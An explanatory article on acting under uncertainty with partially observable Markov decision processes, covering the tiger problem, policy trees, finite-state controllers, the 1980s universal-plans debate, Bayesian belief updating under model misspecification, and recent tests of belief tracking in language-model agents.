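# Acting under uncertainty: how agents form policies from forecasts, desirability and limited time to think

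## Acting in a world that is partly hidden and keeps changing

Acting under uncertainty means choosing what to do without seeing everything that matters or being sure what one's actions will bring about. Economists, statisticians, engineers and computer scientists all study this problem, and much of their work uses the same mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this model, an agent receives partial and sometimes misleading information about a changing world, acts, and then repeats the process. Given probabilities for how the world behaves and a numerical value for how good or bad each event is, the best way for the agent to act is mathematically defined, though finding it often takes too much computation to be practical.

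An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Everything outside the agent is its environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. When the robot tries to move, it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and when it tries to turn, it sometimes overshoots. Its sensors also make mistakes, so a corridor can look like a corner. Even with a perfect map, the robot may not know where it is. Its uncertainty can also be split between places that are far apart. For example, it might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of the building but have no idea whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

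### States, observations and histories

A state is a description of the environment. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, asks that it leave "no relevant aspect undescribed". Which aspects are relevant depends on what the agent cares about. A cook who cares only whether the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten needs two states, while one who cares about all twelve eggs needs 4,096, one for each combination of good and bad. Savage's states cover all of time, whereas a state in a POMDP describes a single moment, and the environment moves from one state to another in discrete time steps.

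The "Markov" in the model's name refers to a condition on these states. The current state and the agent's action must together determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that knowing how the environment reached that state would not improve the prediction. Whoever builds the model can make this condition hold by adding information to the states. For example, if a robot moves less reliably when its battery is low, the state has to include the battery's charge.

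The agent does not see the state. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, which depends on the state but need not reveal it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write the agent's history as a sequence of alternating actions and observations, starting with the first action. An agent that responded only to the latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, even if reaching its destination required different actions. It does better with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history it might meet (a plan, by contrast, is a list of actions fixed in advance). Since histories grow without limit, the agent can replace the full history with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the environment might now be in, and revise it after every observation.

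### Probability, expectation and the horizon

Probability here means degree of belief. The robot's floor is fixed rather than random, so giving the fourth floor a probability of 0.7 describes the robot's information. Savage defends this "personalistic" view against statisticians who reserve probability for repeatable events. Those statisticians therefore cannot assign a probability to a proposition being true, or work out which of several actions looks most promising given the results of an experiment. Savage accepts that, on his view, two reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree. Kaelbling and colleagues also call the robot's probabilities subjective, but they make the strong assumption that the agent's model of its environment is correct. Under that assumption, the agent's beliefs match the true chances, and an agent that expects to do well on average will do so.

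"On average" refers to expected value, which is the sum of the values an uncertain quantity could take, each multiplied by its probability. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) gives an example with two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate digging machine. Each time the machine enters a mine, it either brings out a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks beyond repair and brings out nothing. Suppose that Anaconda holds 120 kilograms and Bonanza 60, that a successful dig brings out half of what is left, and that the machine survives a dig with probability 0.5 in Anaconda and 0.9 in Bonanza. The expected yield of one dig is then 0.5 × 60 = 30 kilograms in Anaconda and 0.9 × 30 = 27 kilograms in Bonanza.

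Anaconda is the better choice if there is time for only one dig, but with time for two it is better to start with Bonanza. Anaconda followed by Bonanza yields 30 + 0.5 × 27 = 43.5 kilograms on average, because the machine survives the first dig only half the time. Bonanza followed by Anaconda yields 27 + 0.9 × 30 = 54. Digging twice in the same mine is worse than either. Lengthening the agent's horizon, the number of steps it takes into account, from one to two therefore reverses its first decision.

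It is rare to know in advance exactly how many steps there will be. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore prefer, for most purposes, an endless horizon with a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward is a number attached to a single step, and the agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.75, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 10 × 0.75³, or about 4.2. With γ at 0, only the present step's reward counts. Discounting keeps the endless sum finite, and it can represent the risk of stopping instead of impatience. An agent that values every reward equally, but faces a probability of 1 − γ at each step that everything will stop, expects the same total. At γ = 0.75, such an agent can expect to last four steps.

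The choice between a fixed horizon and discounting changes how an agent behaves. With a fixed horizon, the best policy depends on how many steps remain, because near the end an agent may have reason to do things it would never do with a long future ahead. With endless discounting, the expected future always has the same length, so at least one best policy stays the same over time. Neither method is entirely satisfactory. An agent that looks ahead only to a fixed horizon still has to judge how good its position will be when it gets there, and the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, points out that judging this precisely would require planning beyond the horizon. Discounting makes errors in that judgement matter less. For agents that go on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues concede that discounting is a convenient approximation and that the average reward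 per step would probably be a better target.

### The POMDP and the tiger problem

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states and always knows which one it is in. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) describes a more general model, in which the agent is unsure of its current state but can gather some information about it before acting.

In each step of a POMDP, the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward that depends on *s* and *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′*, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives an observation *o*, with probabilities that depend on *s′* and *a*. The same action can change the state and provide information, so the model has no separate category for actions that gather information. For example, a robot that drives into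 a wall changes its position and also learns that it was in a dead end.

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* as a variation on a classic puzzle. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a large reward. Each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the other side otherwise. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again and the problem repeats. The agent must decide how long to listen before opening a door.

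| Part of a POMDP | What it specifies | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every condition the environment might be in | Tiger on the left; tiger on the right |
| Actions | Everything the agent can do in one step | Listen; open left; open right |
| Observations | Everything the agent might perceive | Hear the tiger on the left; hear it on the right |
| Transition probabilities, T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | The chance that action *a* takes the environment from *s* to *s′* | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door puts it behind either door with probability 0.5 |
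| Observation probabilities, O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) | The chance of perceiving *o* when action *a* has led to *s′* | After listening, 0.85 for the true side and 0.15 for the other; after opening a door, 0.5 for each |
| Rewards, R(*s*, *a*) | What the agent gains or loses by doing *a* in state *s* | Listening −1; the right door +10; the tiger's door −100 |

Besides these six parts, one has to specify the agent's starting beliefs and a horizon or discount factor, which some authors count as parts of the model and others treat separately. An agent that has just met a tiger presumably knows where the tiger was, but the last entry for observations can ignore this because the tiger has a new position by then and the old knowledge is useless.

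This is a well-designed toy problem. The penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success. Gathering evidence carries only a small penalty, but the evidence is unreliable, and acting on it wipes out everything the agent has learned. MIT's lecture slides *Partially observable MDPs* (2026) still use the problem to teach the subject. Chattopadhayay and Halder use it, alongside a simulated cyberattack, to test agents built on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Researchers also apply the general model to such agents. *TIDE* (2026) uses POMDPs to model language-model agents solving block-stacking puzzles and working in a simulated online shop. A whole run scores 1 if the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) defines its partly hidden tasks in the same terms.

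### Three questions and where they came from

An agent facing the doors, or any other choice, has to settle what to expect, what to want, and how long to think. It has to predict what it will probably hear and find if it behaves in one way or another. It also has to weigh the outcomes. The tiger problem treats a mauling as ten times as bad as the prize is good, but that ratio, and who chose it, are open to question. Finally, the agent has to decide how much effort to put into working out the answer before it acts. Deciding how long to think is easily confused with deciding how long to listen. Listening brings in new evidence, while thinking works out what follows from the evidence the agent already has. The tiger problem sets no penalty for thinking.

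In autobiographical passages that Dreyfus collected, the mathematician Bellman recalls taking up "multistage decision processes" in 1949 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when a colleague suggested the topic. He chose the name dynamic programming the following year. His central idea was to find the best decision in the current state, given that the best decisions will follow, instead of comparing whole sequences of decisions. Savage's book, first published in 1954, derived both personal probability and utility, a numerical measure of how desirable outcomes are, from a consistent person's preferences among acts. In 1955, Simon objected that there was no evidence of anyone performing the calculations assumed by the economic theory of the day in a choice of any complexity. He proposed studying how organisms choose with limited knowledge and limited powers of computation,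 an approach later called bounded rationality. Work on hidden states came from operations research, the mathematics of running factories, fleets and stockrooms. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP, and Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) treated the problem as one of control engineering. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik gave a method of solution and applied it to maintaining a machine whose internal condition nobody can see directly. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the model in the 1990s, when Cassandra and colleagues argued that it fitted planning problems that researchers in the field already cared about.

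### What the model leaves out

*Partially Observable Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, labels the model "non-learning, single agent, offline, perfect rationality", each of which is a simplification.

The agent does not know where the tiger is, but it knows the rules, including that its hearing is right 85 times in 100. Monahan states explicitly that the decision maker knows every element of the process except the current state. An agent that is unsure of its own hearing could make its accuracy part of the state. In Savage's similar example, a cook who is unsure whether the sixth egg is rotten, and also whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, can recognise four states of the world instead of two. In principle, this works for any uncertainty the agent can list, but not for possibilities that never occurred to it,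 and Simon complains that the classical scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences". According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage himself firmly held that the theory is valid only in a "small world", one where it is feasible to look ahead to everything.

A POMDP also has only one agent. Other people and machines can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities. This may be adequate for traffic, but it fails if a keeper places the tiger after guessing which door the agent favours, because the right probabilities then depend on the agent's own policy. Bellman already needed a different equation for two-player contests, in which one player maximises what the other minimises.

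Finally, thinking takes no time or effort in a POMDP. Savage notes that a person who is logical in his sense cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that a calculation would settle, such as a distant digit of π. The agent in a POMDP likewise cannot be uncertain about its own best policy. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player with limited time cannot examine them all, even though the whole board is visible and chess has no random events.

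## Plans and policies

An agent facing the tiger's doors can decide how it will behave throughout before it hears anything. It might fix a list of actions in advance, or let each action depend on what it has heard so far. The plans and policies below differ in how much the agent decides beforehand and what it must keep track of while it acts.

| Form | Definition | What the agent keeps track of |
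|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | A list of actions | Its place in the list |
| Contingent plan | A plan with branches, where the next action depends on what the agent observes; some observations may have no branch | Its place in the plan |
| Policy tree | A contingent plan for a set number of steps, with a branch for every possible observation at every step | Its place in the tree |
| Policy over belief states | A rule that gives an action for every belief state and, if the horizon is fixed, for every number of steps left | Its belief state |
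| Finite-state controller | A finite set of nodes, each with one action and, for every observation, an arrow to the next node | Its current node |
| Repeated replanning | A procedure: work out a plan, carry out the first action or the first few, observe, and work out a new plan | Its belief state, from which it plans again |

Kaelbling and colleagues note that a fixed plan is good enough when the agent knows the starting state and the result of every action is certain, because it would then learn nothing new from its observations. In other cases a policy may do better, and the best policy can never do worse, because every fixed plan is itself a policy that ignores the observations.

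### What a policy tree is worth

Let *p* be a policy tree whose first action is *a*, and let *pₒ* be the smaller tree that the agent follows after observing *o*. Kaelbling and colleagues define the value of *p*, when the environment starts in state *s*, as

V(p, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ O(s′, a, o) V(pₒ, s′)

The first sum runs over every state *s′* and the second over every observation *o*. The value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the remaining steps, taken over the states the action might lead to and the observations the agent might make there. When only one step is left, the value is R(s, a). The agent does not know the state, so it averages V(p, s) over all states, weighting each by its probability in the belief state.

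Suppose the agent at the doors has three actions left, starts from even odds and does not discount. The best fixed plan is to listen three times, which is worth −3 points. An agent following a fixed plan cannot use the reports, so whenever it opens a door, it does so at even odds and loses 45 points on average.

A better policy is to listen twice, open the other door if both reports place the tiger on the same side, and otherwise listen again. The two reports are both correct with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, so opening a door contributes 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975. With the remaining probability of 0.255 the reports disagree, and the third listen costs a point. The policy is worth

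−2 + 4.975 − 0.255 = 2.72

Applying the formula from the bottom of the tree upwards gives the same answer. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the rest of the tree is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 7.35 if the tiger really is on the left, and −1 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = −16.85 if it is on the right. After a report that the tiger is on the right, the two values swap. The whole tree is therefore worth −1 + 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85 = 2.72, whichever side the tiger is on.

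The policy's 5.72-point advantage over the best fixed plan comes from responding to reports. An agent that starts from even odds with only two actions left would gain nothing by responding. On the last step, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and a single report makes it 85% sure, so it can do no better than listen twice.

The best tree also depends on what the agent believes at the start. An agent that is 98% sure the tiger is on the left could listen twice and then open the right-hand door whatever it heard, a plan worth 5.8. A policy over belief states covers every starting belief. For the last step, the policy is to open the left door if the probability that the tiger is on the left is below 10%, open the right door if it is above 90%, and listen if it is in between.

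### Replanning instead of planning for contingencies

An agent that replans can respond to what it hears without having stored any responses. In the three-step problem, an agent that considers only fixed plans but makes a new one after every report does as well as the best policy. It listens twice because listening has the smallest expected loss. If the reports agree, it is 97% sure and opening a door is now worth about 6.7 points, so it opens one. It earns 2.72 points on average, although it expected −3 at the start.

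This success is accidental. If the agent could also wait at no cost, its best fixed plan would be to wait three times. Waiting gives it no new information, so it would make the same choice at every step and earn nothing. Listening twice, then opening a door if the reports agree and waiting otherwise, would be worth 2.975. A planner that considers only fixed plans assigns no value to gathering evidence, because no fixed plan can use it.

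Replanning can also stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) gives an abstract example, which can be illustrated with an agent that has to post a letter. If the lamp is on, its planner proposes switching it off and then posting the letter. If the lamp is off, the planner proposes switching it on and then posting the letter. Either plan works if the agent completes it, but an agent that replans after every action will switch the lamp on and off forever. A planner that always returns the shortest plan avoids this loop. How often an agent should replan is a separate question, which depends on the resources that thinking uses.

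### Small controllers for endless problems

When the tiger problem goes on indefinitely, no policy tree of finite depth covers it. With discounting, though, the distant future matters less, and lengthening the horizon by a step eventually leaves the policy's structure unchanged. Kaelbling and colleagues found that this structure first appeared at a horizon of 56 steps, and that at 105 steps their program could no longer detect any change in the values. Because the structure then repeats from step to step, one can redraw the arrows between steps as loops within a single step, which turns an endless policy into a finite-state controller.

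For an agent that starts from even odds, the controller is equivalent to listening until one side leads by two reports, then opening the other door. It needs only five nodes, three for listening (with the reports level, or with either side one ahead) and one for opening each door. After opening a door, the agent returns to the level node. Five nodes are enough because opposite reports cancel out. Hearing the tiger on the left, then the right, then the left again leaves the agent with the same belief as hearing it once on the left. The agent can therefore forget the order of the reports, and it does not need to calculate probabilities while it acts.

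If hearing is only 65% reliable, reports for one side have to lead by five before the agent opens a door. A lead of two would make it only 78% sure. At a lead of four it is 92% sure, and opening a door would already gain about 1.5 points on average, but the best controller keeps listening until the lead reaches five and it is 96% sure. Counting up to five in either direction takes eleven nodes instead of five, though the problem still has two states, three actions and two observations. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no known way to predict the size of the best controller from the size of the problem.

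Some problems have no best controller of any finite size. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, this can happen with only two states, when the best behaviour requires counting. A variant of the tiger problem is one example. The tiger never moves, and the agent hears one report at every step, whatever it does. At every step it also bets on a side, winning a point if it is right but never finding out whether it won. Its best policy is to bet on the side with more reports so far. To always do this, it must remember the exact lead, which can grow to any size. A controller with 100 nodes must treat some different leads alike, perhaps 120 and 150. If the next 130 reports all favour the other side, the agent should change its bet in the first case but not in the second, so the controller gets one of them wrong.

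Runs like this are rare, so the mistakes reduce the expected value only slightly. With discounting, a large enough controller can get arbitrarily close to the best possible value. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, fix the number of nodes in advance and look for the best controller of that size. The method suits large problems in which some simple policy does nearly as well as the best one.

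### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence argued about whether an agent could store its whole policy. Planning programs at the time usually took one starting state and produced a list of actions that led to a goal. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed giving the planner only the goal and having it work out a reaction to every situation it could anticipate. Schoppers called the result a universal plan, which is a policy for an agent that can see the state. Events determine which part of the plan the agent uses. The standard example was a robot stacking blocks near a baby who might move them or knock them down at any moment. In the version in Schoppers's patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, the robot may not touch the baby, snatch blocks back or keep anything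 out of the baby's reach.

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg replied that the table of responses would be too large. An agent with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act, ten sensors give 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ universal plans. Ginsberg then counted the circuits one could build from a given number of logic gates. There are far fewer small circuits than universal plans, so most plans need a number of gates that grows roughly in proportion to 2ⁿ.

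Ginsberg also argued that real problems can be this irregular. In chess, moving one piece by one square may completely change which move is best. If a baby keeps moving a person's blocks, the person might carry two at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. Ginsberg did not object to preparing for likely contingencies, or even "vaguely likely ones", provided that the agent could replan when something else happened.

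Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that stored reactions save time but take more space, and that the extra space was worth using. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, disputed the counting argument itself. That argument concerns arbitrary functions, and the same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because images have so many pixels. But images have structure, and so do the situations in which agents act.

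To back this up, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program for one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Ginsberg had noted that nine blocks allow more than 362,880 arrangements. Blockhead handled 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a decision circuit of 152 gates. It copies a model stack from the bottom up, keeping its place with a few movable markers. If the block it needs is under a pile, it moves the blocks above it to the table one by one, starting from the top. The same steps work whichever blocks are in the way, so the circuit doesn't have to distinguish between those cases.

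The 152 gates do not include Blockhead's visual system, which finds blocks by their letters and identifies what is under each marker. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson depended on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman's visual operations are more general than Nilsson's sensors, but the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. Blockhead also uses its markers as memory, which makes it closer to a controller than to a table. Blockhead is good evidence that a small policy can handle a huge number of situations, but stacking blocks has a simple general method, and no equivalent is known for chess.

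In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) compared the size of a universal plan with the number of states it covers. With N blocks there are about Nᴺ states, but the plan grows only as N³, because its rules contain variables and a single rule can apply to any block. Going from nine blocks to eighteen therefore makes the plan about eight times larger, while the number of states grows by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

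Jonsson and Bäckström showed that such savings are not always available. They called a universal plan small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They encoded logical puzzles as planning problems in which the agent can reach its goal only if the puzzle has a solution. A small, fast universal plan for all these problems would make the puzzles so easy to solve that the polynomial hierarchy, a large part of complexity theory, would collapse, which few computer scientists expect. The difficulty disappears if the plan can be either large or slow. A huge table can supply answers quickly, and a small planner can work out each action from scratch if it has enough time. In the 1989 reply to Ginsberg, Schoppers had rejected both extremes and argued only for using more space.

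Trained neural networks have since become a common way to store a compact policy. Training adjusts the network's weights instead of filling in a table, and the network then produces an action even for situations that never came up in training. Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on solutions to problems from two difficult planning domains, and the networks then solved new problems of the same types. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) treats such networks as circuits, much as Ginsberg did. It reports that compact policies exist for stacking any number of blocks, though they may use more moves than necessary. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a network of fixed size probably cannot solve every case.

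Ginsberg was right that most possible policies are too large to store, but the policy a particular agent needs may be small enough, as it is for block stacking. The policy needed for Sokoban is probably too large. In problems like Sokoban, an agent with a compact policy still has to do some of its planning as it acts, as Ginsberg recommended.

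## Keeping track of what cannot be seen

A policy over belief states is useful only if the agent can work out its belief state as it goes along. The Bayes filter is the procedure for doing this.

### The belief update

Write b(s) for the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and suppose it takes action *a* and then observes *o*. It first predicts where the action has led. For each state *s′*, it adds up T(s, a, s′) b(s) over every state *s* it might have started from. It then weights each prediction by O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing *o* in that state. The weighted numbers usually no longer add up to 1, so it finally divides each by their total. In one line:

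b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The total, P(o | a, b), is the probability the agent would have assigned to *o* just before observing it. The formula is Bayes' theorem, with the predicted belief as the prior.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there, but the other three cells look alike. An attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, it is equally likely to be in any of the three cells other than the goal. It tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

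| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move: predict | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weight by not seeing the goal | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Normalise | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move: predict | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Weight by not seeing the goal | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Normalise | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

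The agent is now 74% sure that it is in cell 4, although every cell it has seen looks the same. Its evidence is that it has not reached the goal, which it probably would have done by now from cell 2.

Without the prediction step, the agent would learn nothing here, because the three ordinary cells fit what it sees equally well. Its belief would stay at one third for each. When Chattopadhayay and Halder left out the weighting step in the tiger problem, the agent's belief stayed at even odds, and in 23 of 25 runs the agent was still listening when time ran out. Leaving out prediction did no clear harm in their tests, but only because nothing in the environments moves during a run.

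Prediction involves every pair of states, so the work can grow with the square of the number of states. An environment with thirty independent yes-or-no features has over a billion states, too many to list. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes two common approximations. A Kalman filter represents the belief as a bell curve, which is exact for some simple systems, and a particle filter represents it as a finite set of guesses. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a single bell curve would not suit their office robot, whose belief may be split between two floors.

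### Why the belief is enough

The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that an agent that has it would learn nothing more about the current state from the details of past actions and observations. The agent can update its belief using only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The belief also determines the probability of each possible next observation and the expected reward of each action. The same policy is therefore optimal after any two histories that produce the same belief, and the agent can treat its beliefs as the states of an ordinary Markov decision process.

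An agent that simplifies by remembering only the most likely state can choose badly, because it ignores how likely the other states are. In the corridor, this shortcut works after the second move, when the agent should head west from cell 4. It doesn't work after the first move, because cells 2 and 4 are equally likely and require opposite moves. In the tiger problem, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is after one report. If it treats that as a fact and opens the other door, it gets 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, whereas listening again loses one point. An agent that always treats the most likely state as certain would never listen, because listening only helps if it is unsure where the tiger is.

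Sufficiency depends on the model being correct and on the state including everything that affects what comes next. Suppose the agent's hearing errors come from a permanent echo, so that if the first report is wrong, every later report is wrong in the same way. A second report adds no information. After two matching reports, the agent calculates that it is 97% sure, when it should be 85% sure. It opens a door expecting to gain an average of 6.7 points, but loses an average of 6.5.

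If the agent merely suspects an echo, its belief about the tiger's position no longer summarises its history. Under the original model, two matching reports and twenty reports that split eleven to nine both make it 97% sure of the tiger's position, but only the split rules out an echo. Adding the echo to the state solves the problem, though the agent must then keep a belief over four states instead of two. If it starts with even odds on there being an echo, two matching reports make it only 90% sure of the tiger's position.

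### When the true world is not in the model

A model can also be wrong in a way its designer never thought of. Occasionally the agent observes something that is impossible under its model, which shows that the model is wrong. The total in the update formula is then zero, so the agent cannot divide by it. Chattopadhayay and Halder's program flags such events for a human to review. Most wrong models can't be detected this way, because they assign at least a small probability to whatever happens.

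With enough data, Bayesian updating often settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves this in a general form, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) covers the case of a finite list of hypotheses. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability ÷ hypothesis's probability) over the data that the true process generates. Suppose an agent's hearing is right 75% of the time, but the agent considers only 50% and 80%. The divergence is about 0.131 for 50% and 0.007 for 80%, so the agent becomes almost certain of 80%, which is false but close enough to be useful.

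This result requires one hypothesis to be closer to the truth than all the others. Suppose instead that the agent believes its hearing is 85% accurate, but the reports are pure chance. "Tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" then fit the reports equally badly. The lead of one side over the other drifts like the lead of heads over tails in repeated coin tosses, and a lead of ten after 100 reports is not unusual. The agent treats that lead as odds of 34 million to one, so it is practically certain where the tiger is, even though it is wrong half the time.

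*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that even a unique closest hypothesis may not be meaningful when the data contain outliers, because the divergence is very sensitive to them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports simulations in which updating also missed a good hypothesis that was in the model. Each data point depended on a coin toss. Heads gave a point at a random horizontal position, with its height scattered around zero, and tails gave a point at exactly (0, 0). The candidate models included the best predictor, a flat line at zero, along with polynomials of degree up to 50, but every candidate assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. Given 100 points, Bayesian updating produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, and in these experiments more data could shift its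 support towards ever more complicated models.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. They choose the power from the data, and in this example it was about 0.4. With that power, a report in the tiger problem would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 5.7. This would only partly help the agent with useless hearing, since a lead of ten reports for one side would still give it odds of about a thousand to one. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause this problem. Their simulations also use independent draws from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes. A wrong belief can therefore keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

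### Language models given an exact belief

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit belief state. The software around the model adds each action and observation to a growing text, and the model must infer the current state from that text at every step. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the model may act differently on two texts that justify the same belief but differ in order or wording. Some agents have a separate memory, but according to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems store conclusions drawn from noisy observations as if they were settled facts.

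In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, described in September 2026, a separate program runs the Bayes filter and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. They tested it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 40 runs of the tiger problem. Each run started with one report and ended when the agent opened a door. They compared this setup with GPT-4o seeing only the latest report, and with GPT-4o keeping a belief in its own words.

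With the engine, the agent found the reward in 38 of 40 runs (95%). Each of the other two found it in 32 (80%), because they opened a door immediately after one report. The agent with the engine listened another 1.45 times on average. Its average return was 3.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.41 to 8.24, against −12 for the others. An agent that always waited until it was 97% sure would succeed 97% of the time, so 38 out of 40 is about what one would expect from a model that can compare a few expected rewards. However, in a separate set of 25 runs with the same settings, the agent with the engine succeeded only 21 times (84%).

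The second test was a simulated attack on six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 states. The agent that kept its belief in words had the highest average return, but the three agents' averages were too close to separate. That agent was also less consistent when different histories should have led to the same belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder list six comparison methods and a replication on an open-weights model in their abstract, but they ran only two of the methods and not the replication.

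These results support giving a model the exact belief when someone can calculate it, at least in a tiny problem. They don't show how to get that belief for web browsing or software repair, where nobody has a table of transition and observation probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes an attempt to learn such tables from partly observed runs, starting from a language model's background knowledge.

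### Beliefs written in words

An agent can also do without the probabilities. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) train a language model to maintain a short written record in place of the full history. The record contains the task, the stage the agent has reached, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions now available and any observations worth saving. Jiang and colleagues state that the record is not a probability distribution over hidden states.

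They tested the method on eight environments from AgentGym, a benchmark that includes household chores, science experiments and word games. Their model completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% and 60.8% for two earlier models trained on the same runs but using full histories. It needed 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for the weaker of the two earlier models; the other's step count was not reported.

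Most of this improvement may come from the example actions rather than the belief, because the training also replaces unhelpful actions in the example runs with helpful ones. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a small model with full histories and ordinary training succeeded 48.5% of the time. Better example actions raised this to 84.5%. Replacing the full histories with the compact record then raised it to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read. The main model also did poorly at Wordle, where every guess should take account of all the earlier clues. It solved 40% of the puzzles, while GPT-4-Turbo, a general-purpose model without this training, solved 88%.

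In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how well PABU, a rival to their own method, transfers to new tasks. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with PABU on one type of text adventure, where it scored 82.2%. It scored 73.5% on treasure hunts but only 32.5% on cooking tasks, where the same model scored 69.5% without this training. Singh and colleagues think a record organised around steady progress suits cooking tasks poorly because their subgoals don't follow a simple sequence.

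Their own agent writes separate claims about the world and labels each on a seven-point scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". It scored 88.0%, 81.0% and 69.0% on the three types of task, so on cooking it only matched the untrained model. Using just two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", reduced its average from 79.3% to 65.3%, which suggests that degrees of certainty help. But the labels are not yet good probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a run, but giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25. This may be partly because the scoring counts "unknown" as a probability of zero.

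### Keeping a belief after contrary evidence

An agent can also receive the right evidence and fail to use it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Wang, Leong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a knife on a table and then goes off to look for a knife. They collected 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld and probed the model's beliefs with yes-or-no questions, comparing how strongly it favoured each answer. Before the action, the model was close to neutral. After choosing the action but before seeing the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved it only slightly, and on average it still favoured the wrong answer.

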